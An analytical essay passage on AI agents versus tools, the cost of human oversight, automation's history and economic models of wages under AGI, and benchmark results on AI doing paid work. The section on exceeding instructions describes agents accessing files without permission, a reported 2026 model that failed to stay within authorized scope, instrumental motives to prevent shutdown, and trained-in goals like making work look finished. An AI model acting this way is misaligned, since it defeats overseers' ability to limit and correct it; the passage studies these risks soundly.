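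Gwern gives the example of high-speed trading, where a firm that waited for someone to approve each order would lose to firms that didn't. He adds that the US Air Force has struggled to find enough people to oversee its drones. People can also get worse at checking a machine as they come to rely on it, as when drivers follow satellite navigation without thinking. In chess, he notes, human partners eventually made mistakes that lost games for the programs. He also says that most airline accidents now result from human error and that it is unclear whether human pilots still make flying safer overall. The accident figure is weak evidence on its own, because it leaves out the accidents that pilots prevented.

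The speed limit applies only when the next step has to wait for the check. A trader can't speed up a single order by hiring more people to approve it. But an insurer with a thousand claims can hire ten people to check them at the same time, so checking costs it money but doesn't limit its speed. People can also check a random sample, or only the actions that are hard to undo. If they check 1 job in 20, a 10-minute check adds an average of half a minute per job.

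Whether a check is worth paying for depends on what it prevents. Suppose an AI makes a costly mistake in 1 job in 100, a reviewer catches half of these mistakes, and each review costs $5. A review then prevents 0.005 mistakes per job on average, so it pays for itself if a mistake costs more than

$5 ÷ 0.005 = $1,000

If the AI improves to 1 mistake in 10,000 jobs, a mistake has to cost more than $100,000 for checking to be worthwhile. Better AI therefore removes the economic case for checking ordinary work, but not for checking decisions where a mistake could be very expensive, such as shutting down a power station. The calculation also leaves out harm to other people, which an employer may have little reason to count. Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow the spread of agents or stop it in places, but he expects the pressure to use them to remain.

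### Whether acting makes a system more intelligent

Gwern's other argument, which would matter even if speed didn't, is that a system becomes better at answering questions when it can choose what to do. One reason is that some pieces of information are much more useful than others.

For example, suppose a system has to find the temperature at which a glue fails, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees. It can test the glue at 500, then at 250 or 750 depending on the result, halving the range each time. Since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, ten tests narrow the range to less than one degree. A system that received test results at random temperatures would need about 2,000 results, on average, to narrow it to one degree, and it could have predicted nearly all of them from earlier ones.

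Some skills are very hard to learn from data that a system has no part in choosing. Gwern points out that a collection of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so there would be nothing to learn from. A robot will make progress if it can try its best movement, see what happens and adjust. He also describes how the Go program AlphaGo reached professional level by learning to predict human moves, and became superhuman only after playing against itself. Data from experts has gaps too, because experts avoid the worst mistakes and so don't show how to recover from them.

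These examples show that making choices helps a system learn, but not all of those choices have to affect the outside world. Gwern counts a network's choices of which part of an image to examine and how long to keep computing as actions, and neither could hurt anyone. AlphaGo played its practice games inside a computer, and a person can use the finished program just to suggest moves. Developers could likewise train a system by letting it act in a simulation and then allow it only to give advice.

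That would be a good compromise where accurate simulations exist, as they do for Go. For a new drug or a business negotiation, the system or someone acting for it would have to try things in the real world. Training is also a concern, because a system that has practised reaching goals a million times may have learned to pursue them, and restricting it to giving advice wouldn't necessarily change that. It would then be closer to an agent locked in a box, which Karnofsky distinguished from his tool.

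Gwern also offers what he calls a "trivial proof" that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool:

1. An agent can do everything a tool can do, because it can take no actions except communicating.
2. Where other actions don't help, it can do this and perform as well as the tool.
3. Where other actions help, it can take them and perform better.
4. Therefore, an agent can always match or beat a tool.

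This is correct as a claim about the best possible agent, because adding options to a list can't make the best option on it worse. But people get whatever agent training happens to produce, not the best possible one. Gwern acknowledges this by assuming that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, and that it will operate long enough for the benefits of trying things out to outweigh the losses.

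A small example shows what happens if the first assumption fails. A company has a system that answers complaints, and considers letting it issue refunds as well. Out of 100 complaints, a refund would gain the company $50 in 10 cases, by keeping a good customer, and lose it $10 in the other 90. The best agent would issue 10 refunds and gain 10 × $50 = $500 compared with the tool. An agent that issues those 10 and also 60 of the wrong ones would come out at

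10 × $50 − 60 × $10 = −$100

The company would have done better with the tool. In this case, the company could measure its losses and retrain the agent, but where mistakes are rare and disastrous, it might not see enough of them to learn from.

The proof also assumes that an option does no harm unless the agent uses it. But other people can act differently because the agent has the option. A swindler has much more reason to fool a system that can pay out money than one that can't. A hospital may let an advisory system read patients' records because the system has no way to send them anywhere. So even a perfectly sensible agent could lose access to information that a tool would get.

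### What developers built

Karnofsky himself came to doubt the tool view. According to *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he had thought the difference between tools and agents might be why AI experts seemed unconcerned about the dangers of AGI. After getting to know the field better, he concluded that they mostly hadn't considered the question. His longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, adds technical reasons. Progress in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, suggested that an effective agent might be easier to build than an effective tool. Neural networks also seemed likely to be much less transparent than he had expected. He still thought tools had some potential, but saw a greater risk that they would prove infeasible.

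The first widely used language models then looked like evidence for his original view. The chatbots of 2022 and 2023 could discuss almost any subject, and they mostly responded only when prompted. They got most of their ability from predicting a fixed collection of text, which is hard to reconcile with Gwern's claim that a system without actions can't get far beyond its data. In a later addition to the essay, Gwern notes that GPT-3 could imitate agents surprisingly well after learning only to predict text. This supports Gwern's view that agency is hard to keep out of a capable system, but it also shows that a system can become quite capable before anyone lets it act.

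But chatbots didn't work the way Karnofsky had pictured. A language model normally calculates the next piece of text without first listing every possible action and scoring each one. The boundary between deciding and acting is therefore in the harness, the software that runs the model and carries out its requests. Developers soon moved that boundary by connecting models to search engines, then letting them run programs and operate a computer. They also used reinforcement learning to make models better at long tasks. A programmer who used to copy code from a chatbot can now ask an agent to edit the files, run the tests and fix whatever fails.

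METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. It then estimates each agent's "time horizon", which is how long people take on tasks that the agent completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 from 2023 and 214 minutes for GPT-5 from 2025. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

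These figures are rough. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. It also says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure for Mythos mainly shows that the model had reached the limit of the test.

A long horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can safely work alone for that long, because half its attempts fail. Suppose an agent has a horizon of 10 hours and is equally likely to go wrong in every hour of a task. It would then complete a task of length t hours with probability

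0.5^(t ÷ 10)

The success rate is 90% for tasks of about an hour and a half, and 99% only for tasks of about nine minutes. The real pattern is unlikely to be so regular, but anyone who needs very reliable results has to check much more often than every 10 hours.

The horizons show that agents have become much more capable, as Gwern's argument predicts. But they don't compare agents with tools, so they can't show that acting made the models more intelligent. His economic prediction has held up better. Developers could have limited their systems to answering questions, but they sold them as agents as soon as the models could do useful work on their own. Gwern went too far only if he meant that people would soon have no part in the process, since someone still has to choose the tasks and check at least some of the results.

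### Exceeding instructions and having other goals

A system can be an agent without being a rival. Suppose a company asks an agent to finish a report by Friday and gives it access to one folder. The agent finds that the figures it needs are in another folder and accesses that folder without permission. It has exceeded its authority, but it did so to finish the report the company asked for. An employee who did the same might be overzealous without being disloyal.

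A rival would have a goal that didn't come from the task. If the company cancelled the report and the agent kept trying to get into the folder, the report could no longer explain its behaviour. It would be stronger evidence if the agent sought the same kind of access during unrelated tasks, or hid what it was doing when the task didn't require secrecy. One incident is rarely enough to show whether an agent has such a goal. Researchers would need to change the task, the instructions and the rewards, and see which changes affected the behaviour.

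In 2026, agents from more than one company went beyond what people had authorized them to do. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests in which it didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope. This is good evidence that people can't yet rely on stated limits alone to constrain agents. It isn't enough to show that agents have goals of their own, since an agent can break a rule just because doing so helps with its task.

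The distinction gets less clear for an agent that plans far ahead. Access, money and not being switched off are useful for almost any goal, including finishing a report. If the report is due on Friday and somebody decides on Thursday to shut the agent down, preventing the shutdown would help it meet the deadline. The agent could therefore come into conflict with people while pursuing the goal they gave it. Goals can also come from training, which rewards whatever behaviour scores well. A system may learn to pursue something that went along with high scores, such as making its work look finished, even though nobody chose that as a goal.

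The difference matters most when developers decide how to respond. If an agent broke a rule because nobody told it clearly how much the rule mattered, clearer instructions may solve the problem. They won't be enough if training has given it a different goal, because the agent may follow them only when they suit that goal. Developers would have to change the training and then check whether the goal was gone, which is difficult when the agent's own explanations can be wrong. Limits in the harness help in both cases, because an agent with no means of making a payment can't make one, whatever its goal.

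## How machines replace or complement human work

An AI that never exceeds its instructions can still put people out of work, and so can a machine that has no autonomy and does only one task. Calculating machines, for example, ended an occupation that had lasted nearly two hundred years.

### Occupations that narrow machines ended

The workers were the human "computers" Turing had in mind in 1936, and the word kept that meaning until the 1950s, according to Communications of the ACM. David Alan Grier traces the occupation's history in *When Computers Were Human* (Princeton University Press). The book begins with three French astronomers who computed the orbit of Halley's comet around its 1758 return, and ends with an electronic computer predicting the orbit for 1986.

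Employers sometimes split the work into steps so small that the workers needed hardly any mathematics. A Slashdot review of the book describes a group who were not allowed to subtract, multiply or divide. Gertrude Blanch, the mathematician in charge, had them write positive numbers in black and negative numbers in red. A poster gave the rules for adding two numbers of the same colour, and anyone with one of each colour passed the sheets to another team. These rules are no harder than the six that let Turing's machine add, so a machine didn't need general intelligence to replace the people who followed them.

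By the end of the Second World War, Virginia Tucker oversaw about 400 women computers at the Langley aeronautical laboratory, according to Dudley Observatory's *What Happened to the Women Computers?* Electronic computers proved faster and eventually more reliable, and The Christian Science Monitor's review of Grier's book says human computers quickly disappeared. The first programmers were also women, but programming was a different occupation and didn't necessarily employ the same people.

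The evidence is clearer for telephone operators, who connected each call by plugging a wire into a board. An exchange with N subscribers has N × (N − 1) ÷ 2 possible connections, or about 50 million for 10,000 subscribers, so manual switching became very expensive as the network grew. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, installed mechanical switches in exchanges serving over half of the network. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) used census records to compare cities that adopted the switches at different times. It found that the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50 to 80% immediately after a city adopted them.

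They also used family trees from a genealogy website to follow individual operators, many of whom had changed their names when they married. Ten years later, operators from the cities that changed over were less likely to have a job than similar operators elsewhere, and those who had one were more likely to be in a lower-paying occupation. Young women who entered the labour market after the change were as likely to find work as earlier generations. Many became secretaries, mostly in industries that hadn't employed secretaries before, and others took lower-paid jobs such as serving food. Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that employers found new uses for the labour the switches had freed up, though the recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression.

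So a local economy can recover from automation even if many of the people who lost their jobs don't. The recovery also depended on how few tasks the machine could do. A telephone switch couldn't type letters or serve food, so it couldn't do the jobs that young women took instead.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks and ask which ones a machine can do. In 2003, David Autor and colleagues argued that machines could do "routine" tasks, where people can state the rules they follow, but not tasks that depend on knowledge people struggle to put into words. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *What Will Remain for People to Do* argues that attempts to draw a fixed line like this have failed. Neural networks show why, since they can do tasks without anyone stating the rules.

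The task model is still useful without a fixed line between human and machine tasks. In a version by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, machines displace people from some tasks, but higher productivity and new kinds of work can offset the loss. The net effect on a job depends on how much of the work the machine does and how much more of the product people buy when its price falls.

In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) says that an AI may read mammograms better than a radiologist but can't do the other 26 tasks in the job, such as comforting a worried patient. He and two colleagues checked 950 occupations in 2018 and found none in which machine learning could do every task. This finding may be out of date because it predates today's language models. He also points out that jet engines allowed each pilot to carry far more passengers, but demand for air travel grew so much that airlines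 employed more pilots.

Suppose an analyst's report takes eight hours of calculation and two hours of judgement, and a free tool then does all the calculation instantly. Each report now takes two hours instead of ten, so an analyst can produce five times as many in the same time. If competition forces analysts to pass on the whole saving, the price of a report falls to a fifth of what it was.

The price elasticity of demand, e, measures how strongly sales respond to price. If e stays constant, a price five times lower multiplies sales by 5^e. Each report needs only a fifth as much labour, so the total labour needed changes by a factor of

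5^e ÷ 5 = 5^(e − 1)

If clients bought 100 reports a month before the tool arrived, the results are:

| | Reports a month | Total hours of work | Hours of judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 100 | 1,000 | 200 |
| After, if e = 0.5 | 224 | 447 | 447 |
| After, if e = 1 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After, if e = 1.5 | 1,118 | 2,236 | 2,236 |

The same tool, with the same intelligence, therefore cuts total work to about 45% of its old level if e is 0.5 and raises it to about 2.2 times that level if e is 1.5.

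The effect on workers also depends on who did which task. In every row, the amount of judgement to do increases after the tool arrives. If clerks did the calculation and analysts did the judgement, the clerks would lose all their work even at e = 1.5, while the analysts would have more than twice as much as before even at e = 0.5. If each person did both tasks, everyone would share the gain or loss.

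These results assume that prices fall by the full amount of the saving. A firm with no competitors might keep its price the same and keep the saving as profit, and then nobody would order more reports. Demand also has a limit, since even free reports take time to read.

Higher demand can't preserve an occupation if a machine does the whole job. When calculation became cheap, people did vastly more of it, but human computers didn't benefit because machines did the extra calculations.

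### When the machine also does the judgement

Suppose that a general AI system can do the two hours of judgement as well as the analyst can, using $20 worth of computing per report. Clients have no reason to pay a person more than $20 for that work, which is $10 an hour. If they order ten times as many reports, they can buy ten times as much computing, so higher demand no longer raises the analyst's wage above that level. If the cost of computing falls to $2 per report, the most the analyst can charge falls to $1 an hour.

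A narrow machine can cap a wage in the same way, but a clerk who lost calculation work could look for a job that the calculator couldn't do. A general system may be able to do that job too, in which case it would cap the wage in each occupation the worker tries.

In a passage from *Superintelligence* that Afflictor reprints, the philosopher Nick Bostrom warns that a technology can complement labour at first and replace it later. Carriages and ploughs made horses more productive before cars and tractors replaced them. *What About the Horses* replies that engines were perfect substitutes for horses, but AI isn't a perfect substitute for people. It adds that people can use new technology, which horses can't, and that people own the AI systems and will spend some of the profits on things other people make. The point about technology holds as long as a person with an AI can do more than the AI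 alone. Human ownership of AI helps workers only if they own some of it or the owners want to buy what workers sell.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, turns the wage cap into a general result. He defines AGI as the ability to do every kind of valuable work using enough computing, and assumes that the supply of computing keeps growing. The most that a worker can earn is

A × α

where α is the amount of computing that would replace an hour of the person's work, and A is the value of what one more unit of computing would produce. The cap isn't zero, because computing is never free in his model. Anyone who does useful work saves some computing, which can then produce something else.

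In the long run, the cap on total wages stays fixed while the economy grows with the supply of computing. If total wages can't exceed 100, they could be as much as half of all income when income is 200, but at most 1% when it is 10,000. Restrepo concludes that labour's share of income approaches zero and nearly all income goes to the owners of computing.

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn more than before AGI. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without AGI, produce things in the old way and earn their old wages. He acknowledges that this argument holds only if people and computing are the only scarce resources. A zone without AGI would need land and energy too, and would have to outbid AI companies for them. The result also concerns total wages, so many individual workers could still earn less.

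### Four paths for wages

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, use a different model and find that wages can collapse. They divide work into tiny tasks, rank these by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and assume that automation moves up the ranking. In line with Moravec's paradox, adding two numbers ranks near the bottom and walking over uneven ground ranks much higher.

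Let a be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital (machines of all kinds) and L the amount of labour. With the values that Korinek and Suh use, and as long as labour is scarce, output is

0.5 ÷ (a² ÷ K + (1 − a)² ÷ L)

The wage is what one more unit of labour would add to output. They start with a = 0.608, K = 4.6 and L = 1. The formula gives the figures below, except in the rows for 90% and 100%, where labour is no longer scarce and output is 0.5 × (K + L).

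| Share of tasks automated | Capital | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 4.6 | 2.14 | 1.40 |
| 70% | 4.6 | 2.54 | 1.17 |
| 80% | 4.6 | 2.79 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 4.6 | 2.80 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 20 | 6.94 | 3.86 |
| 100% | 20 | 10.50 | 0.50 |

In the first four rows, output rises while the wage falls by almost two thirds, even though machines still can't do everything. When machines can do 90% of tasks, workers who did only what machines can't would all be crowded into the remaining tenth. Some of them are more useful doing the same tasks as the machines, where each adds only as much as a unit of capital does. With 4.6 units of capital, workers start doing this once machines can do about 82% of tasks.

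More capital can reverse the fall in wages. With 20 units, the machines do so much of the automated 80% that the remaining tasks limit output, and the wage is far higher than at the start. Korinek and Suh therefore describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and capital accumulation. But once machines can do every task, the wage is 0.50 however much capital there is.

They simulate four scenarios:

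- **Business as usual:** Each year machines learn to do 1% of the tasks they couldn't do before. Output grows by about 2% a year and wages keep rising.
- **AGI in 20 years:** Wages rise a little and then collapse before automation is complete, while growth reaches 18% a year.
- **AGI in 5 years:** Wages collapse after about three years.
- **A burst of automation:** Machines quickly take over many tasks, but a long tail remains that only people can do. Wages collapse and then start to recover around the ninth year, once there is enough capital.

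The 18% figure follows from assumptions about how much capital produces, how fast it wears out and how patient people are: (0.5 − 0.1 − 0.04) ÷ 2 = 0.18. It is not a forecast, and the order of events is more informative because it shows that wages could fall well before AGI arrives.

The two models give different results for total wages partly because Korinek and Suh's workers depend on capital from the start. When machines can do everything, each unit of capital earns more without workers, so workers who wanted to return to the old methods would have to pay much more for their equipment. Land and energy pose a similar problem in Restrepo's zone without AGI.

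### Comparative advantage when computing is scarce

Some economists reply that people will have work even if AI is better at everything, because AI can't do everything at once. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, compare this to people trading with ants. However weak the ants are, they could do something useful while people spend their time on something better.

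Suppose a law firm has to review contracts and write a letter to the client about each one. In an hour, a computer can review 20 contracts or write 10 letters, while a person can review one contract or write two letters. The computer is faster at both, but it gives up two contract reviews for each letter it writes, while the person gives up only half a review, so the firm should give the person the letters.

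In an hour, the person produces two letters, which saves the firm a fifth of an hour of computing. If computing costs $200 an hour, the firm will pay the person up to $40 an hour. If it costs $5, the firm will pay up to $1. The person's comparative advantage is the same in both cases, so it ensures that they have something worth trading but not that they can earn enough to live on.

Dividing the work between people and computers also stops making sense as computing becomes abundant. If the firm gets ten times as many computers and no more people, it can review ten times as many contracts, but it will have nobody to write the extra letters, so it will have to use some computers for letters too. Restrepo uses this argument to show why machines eventually do some of every kind of work that growth depends on, even where people have a comparative advantage.

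How soon this could happen depends on how much computing a job takes. Restrepo cites estimates of 10²¹ operations a second for the world's computing capacity and 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for a human brain. If an artificial worker needed as much computing as a brain, the world could run only 1,000 to 100,000 of them, and human labour would be safe for a long time. But the estimate of capacity dates from 2023, and the brain isn't a reliable guide to what a machine needs. Korinek and Suh suggest that people use the equivalent of billions of operations to do a sum that a computer does in one.

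### Work that people want a person to do

Some jobs may also stay with people because customers or voters want a human in them. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. In their model, wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything, if there are enough of these jobs.

Restrepo doubts that people will insist on the human touch. He imagines an AI that matches the world's best therapists, knows a patient perfectly and never gets tired, and asks whether the patient would still prefer a person. He asks the same about parents with a sick child. These examples are persuasive because people see a doctor mainly to get better. They are less persuasive for a priest or a live musician, because the person may be part of what people want, and more computing can't provide that.

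Restrepo expects people to keep some jobs. He distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which doesn't. Energy production and science are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and crafts may be supplementary. Machines might never do some supplementary work, because the computing power would be more valuable elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reported this as a claim that most human work won't be automated, but Restrepo calls it only an "intriguing possibility".

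People who keep supplementary jobs in his model would also have little prospect of a raise. They keep these jobs because so many workers are available to do them that wages are too low for automation to pay off. If wages rose above the cost of the computing, employers would automate the work.

Customers' preference for human workers can support high wages only if no affordable amount of computing can substitute for a person, and if customers spend more on such work as they get richer. Wages also depend on how many people need these jobs. If most of the workforce tried to become musicians and priests, even a real preference for humans might not keep wages high for all of them.

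### Bottlenecks that keep people employed

A task that only people can do becomes more valuable when machines speed up everything around it, as the analyst's judgement did. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) applies this to physical work. If cognitive tasks are much cheaper to automate than physical ones, and people still do some of the physical ones, workers can keep a share of income even if computing grows without limit. Restrepo reaches the opposite result because he assumes that computers can eventually control machines to do all physical work. The paper's argument therefore holds only as long as robots can't do the remaining jobs or cost too much.

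Wages in a bottleneck can also fall suddenly. Restrepo describes a transition in which computing is plentiful but nobody knows how to automate certain tasks. People who can do those tasks earn a premium until researchers find a method, and then their wages drop at once to the cost of the computing that can do the same work. When computing is scarce instead, firms automate gradually and workers have more time to move to other work. Even before a bottleneck disappears, people displaced from other jobs may move into it and push wages down there, as in Korinek and Suh's figures for 90% automation.

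New occupations don't necessarily create new bottlenecks. Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs mostly recombine old mental operations. Writing prompts for an AI was a new job, but it consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the result and trying again. A machine that can already do those things can do the new job from the start.

Jobs may last longer than these models suggest because machines can be hard to fit into an organization. AT&T took nearly a century to automate call switching. Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, explain that almost every other activity in the business had developed around the operators, so the company first had to adapt itself and the technology to each other. A general AI might require less adaptation because it could use the same software and forms as the employee it replaced, but it would still have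 to be reliable enough for other employees to depend on.

### The Turing Trap

Brynjolfsson thinks that developers, businesses and governments put too much effort into building AI that imitates people. He calls the danger the Turing Trap, after Turing's imitation game. He argues that when AI makes workers more capable, employers still need them, so they can bargain for a share of the gains. If AI replaces them, they lose their income and that bargaining power. Even if a government pays them generously, they depend on whoever controls the machines to continue the payments.

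He also argues that replacing people creates less value than helping them do new things. Suppose the inventor Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece, from herding sheep to bleeding the sick. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and pottery, but no modern medicine. Most of the value economies have created since then comes from goods and services that didn't exist at the time.

Brynjolfsson argues that the incentives nevertheless favour replacement. Researchers like to copy human abilities because they know the task is possible. Managers find it easier to swap a machine into an existing process than to redesign it. The United States taxes labour more heavily than capital, with top federal rates in 2021 of 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains. He would remove or reverse this difference and subsidize training. *Closer to Language than Steam* (2025) makes a similar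 case for tax breaks or research funding for AI that complements workers, such as tools that help teachers adapt lessons to each student.

Removing a tax advantage for replacing people seems sensible whatever happens with AGI. Subsidizing the right kind of AI is harder, because a tool's design doesn't determine whether it complements or replaces workers. The free calculation tool could cut the total amount of work or double it, depending on demand. Brynjolfsson accepts that the distinction can be tricky in practice, so he prefers broad incentives to rules about particular technologies.

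The distinction between assisting workers and replacing them is harder to maintain when an AI is general. If an AI can help a teacher plan lessons, mark essays and answer questions, a school may ask how much of the teaching the AI could do alone. Limiting the AI's autonomy, which Aguirre recommends for other reasons, would keep a person involved, but the school might need only one teacher where it used to need five.

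The Daedalus example also applies less well to AGI than to narrow machines. Daedalus's robots could do only what the Greeks already did, so nobody would have invented antibiotics. A system that could do every kind of work could also do the research that leads to new goods. Brynjolfsson's claim that helping people creates more value than replacing them would then apply only where a person and an AI together did better than the AI alone.

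His argument about bargaining power doesn't have this weakness, since it gets stronger as people become less necessary. Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation could raise wages significantly, but would mean giving up a growing share of output. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing as a public resource and sharing the returns. Under either plan, people would need some way to stop a later government or the owners of the machines from taking the money back, and they could no longer do that by threatening to strike.

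## What happens to work when AI is used

Economic models can show how wages would change if machines could do more tasks, but not how many tasks machines can do now. The most direct way to find that out is to give an AI a job that a customer has already paid a person to do, and ask whether the customer would have accepted the AI's work instead.

### Freelance projects done by AI alone

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include animations, floor plans, product designs, games and data analysis. The professionals spent an average of 29 hours on each project, and the median price was $200. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and three people compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if most of them think its work meets the brief as well as the professional's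 and that a reasonable client would accept it.

In October 2025, Manus, the best of six agents, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' work, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. Some videos lasted 8 seconds when the client had asked for 8 minutes. The few successes were mostly sound effects, logos, reports and charts.

The best score has risen quickly since then:

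| Date | Best system | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November figure comes from a Dutch news article, Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). Fable 5.2 is far ahead of the others; Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each complete about 21%.

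Some of the increase comes from better test conditions. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, a desktop with over 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticized their work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. But longer time limits and more software can't explain most of the rise, because Claude models already had both when they scored about 4%. The critic may have helped more. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, three times that of the other two models in the July test.

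Welingelichte Kringen quotes the Center for AI Safety as saying that the score doubles every three months, which fits the table. It can't keep doubling for much longer, because one more doubling would take it to 83% and a second past 100%. Mazeika and colleagues also left out a lot of remote work by excluding anything that requires talking to the client or working in a team. Even a score of 100% therefore wouldn't mean AI could do every remote job.

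### Professional tasks judged by experts

AI scored much higher on *GDPval*, a test by OpenAI's researchers (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). They asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to turn their own work into tasks. The 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations and take an expert about seven hours on average. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote for a customer. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the AI's work with a person's without knowing which was which.

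In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the person on 47.6% of these tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5, the highest official score so far. OpenAI designed the test and reported the result, so an outside check would be useful, though OpenAI also reported 80.3% for a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.7.

GPT-5.5 completed only 6.3% of the freelance projects. These projects take people about four times as long, but that can't account for most of the gap, because the Center for AI Safety found that models were no less likely to succeed on long freelance projects than on short ones. An agent may write a program in minutes that would take a person hours, yet fail to transcribe a piece of music that a musician could transcribe quickly. Length may still matter for office work, since scores on GDPval fall as tasks get longer.

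The kind of work seems more important. As Brand and Burnham explain, GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, typically delivered as documents and spreadsheets. The freelance projects consist largely of images, video and 3D models, because the evaluators must be able to judge the results by looking or listening. Current models are worse at operating graphics programs and at noticing flaws in a picture. For a bathroom design, GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show had no textures and the wrong shapes.

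Neither test covers much of the work of figuring out what needs to be done. In both, the AI gets all the information it needs and must produce a finished result without asking questions. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the instructions to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. Employees have to work out context all the time, so a model that wins 85% of these comparisons can't necessarily do 85% of the job.

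A newer model can do worse at office tasks while improving at most other things. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports dozens of results but none for GDPval, a test of office tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, runs its own version of the test and rated Astra about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This gap means that Astra's work would win a direct comparison with Sol's about 44% of the time. Astra took about half as many steps per task as Sol, so it may have stopped too early.

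### Gradual improvement and sudden success

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI mostly improved gradually across a broad range of tasks, with little sign of abrupt jumps on a few. The paper uses over 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged how well AI did more than 6,000 text-based tasks. The jump from 16% to 41% in four months may therefore not mean that AI suddenly became able to do a new kind of work.

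These findings are compatible because a client either accepts work or doesn't. Suppose the quality of an AI's work rises by five points a year on every project, and clients accept anything above 70. If most projects start at 60, clients will reject them for two years and then start accepting nearly all of them at once. Mazeika and colleagues saw the first half of this pattern in 2025. Newer agents were steadily getting closer to finishing the projects, but almost none of their work was good enough, so an employer who looked only at completed projects would have had little warning of a jump in acceptances.

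### The time it takes to check the work

An AI that often does as well as an expert doesn't save an expert's time to the same extent, because somebody has to find out whether it has succeeded this time. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate the saving for an expert who tries the AI once, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if it isn't good enough. If w is the chance that the AI's work is good enough, the expected time is

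AI's time + review time + (1 − w) × expert's time

The tasks took experts 404 minutes on average and took 109 minutes to review. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes and had a w of 0.39, so the expected time is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

GPT-5 was 90 times faster than the expert, but using it made the expert only 1.12 times faster. The first two rows of this table use their figures, and the other two assume that a better model takes as long as GPT-5 and that its work takes as long to review:

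| Chance that the AI's work is good enough | Expected time | Speed compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% (GPT-4o) | 464 minutes | 0.87 times |
| 39% (GPT-5) | 360 minutes | 1.12 times |
| 85% | 174 minutes | 2.3 times |
| 100% | 114 minutes | 3.6 times |

Experts using GPT-4o would have done better to ignore it. Even a perfect AI would make them less than four times faster if they still checked everything. Gwern described this same limit using invented times, but this estimate uses measured ones.

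The real saving could be larger, since people get quicker at reviewing and can fix a flawed document instead of starting again. It could also be smaller, because the calculation doesn't include the harm from serious mistakes. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. Since GPT-5 failed on about 60% of tasks, that is nearly 2 in every 100 tasks. A company that stopped checking the work to save time would be exposed to all of these mistakes.

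It would help if an AI could check the work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the freelance projects and tuned it to agree with people's judgments of earlier AI models. But the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. To catch the fake bathroom picture, the judge would have had to open the 3D model and look at it, and current agents are bad at using 3D software.

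### Research questions with no known answer

The work in both tests has a fairly clear result, such as a logo or a quote. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a job in which much of the work is deciding what counts as a good result. They used the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One paper was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that works on tables receives data unlike any it has seen before.

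An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for its own running costs, and more money for experiments on rented chips. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's two papers as they would review conference submissions, and gave them 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6, both of which mean rejection.

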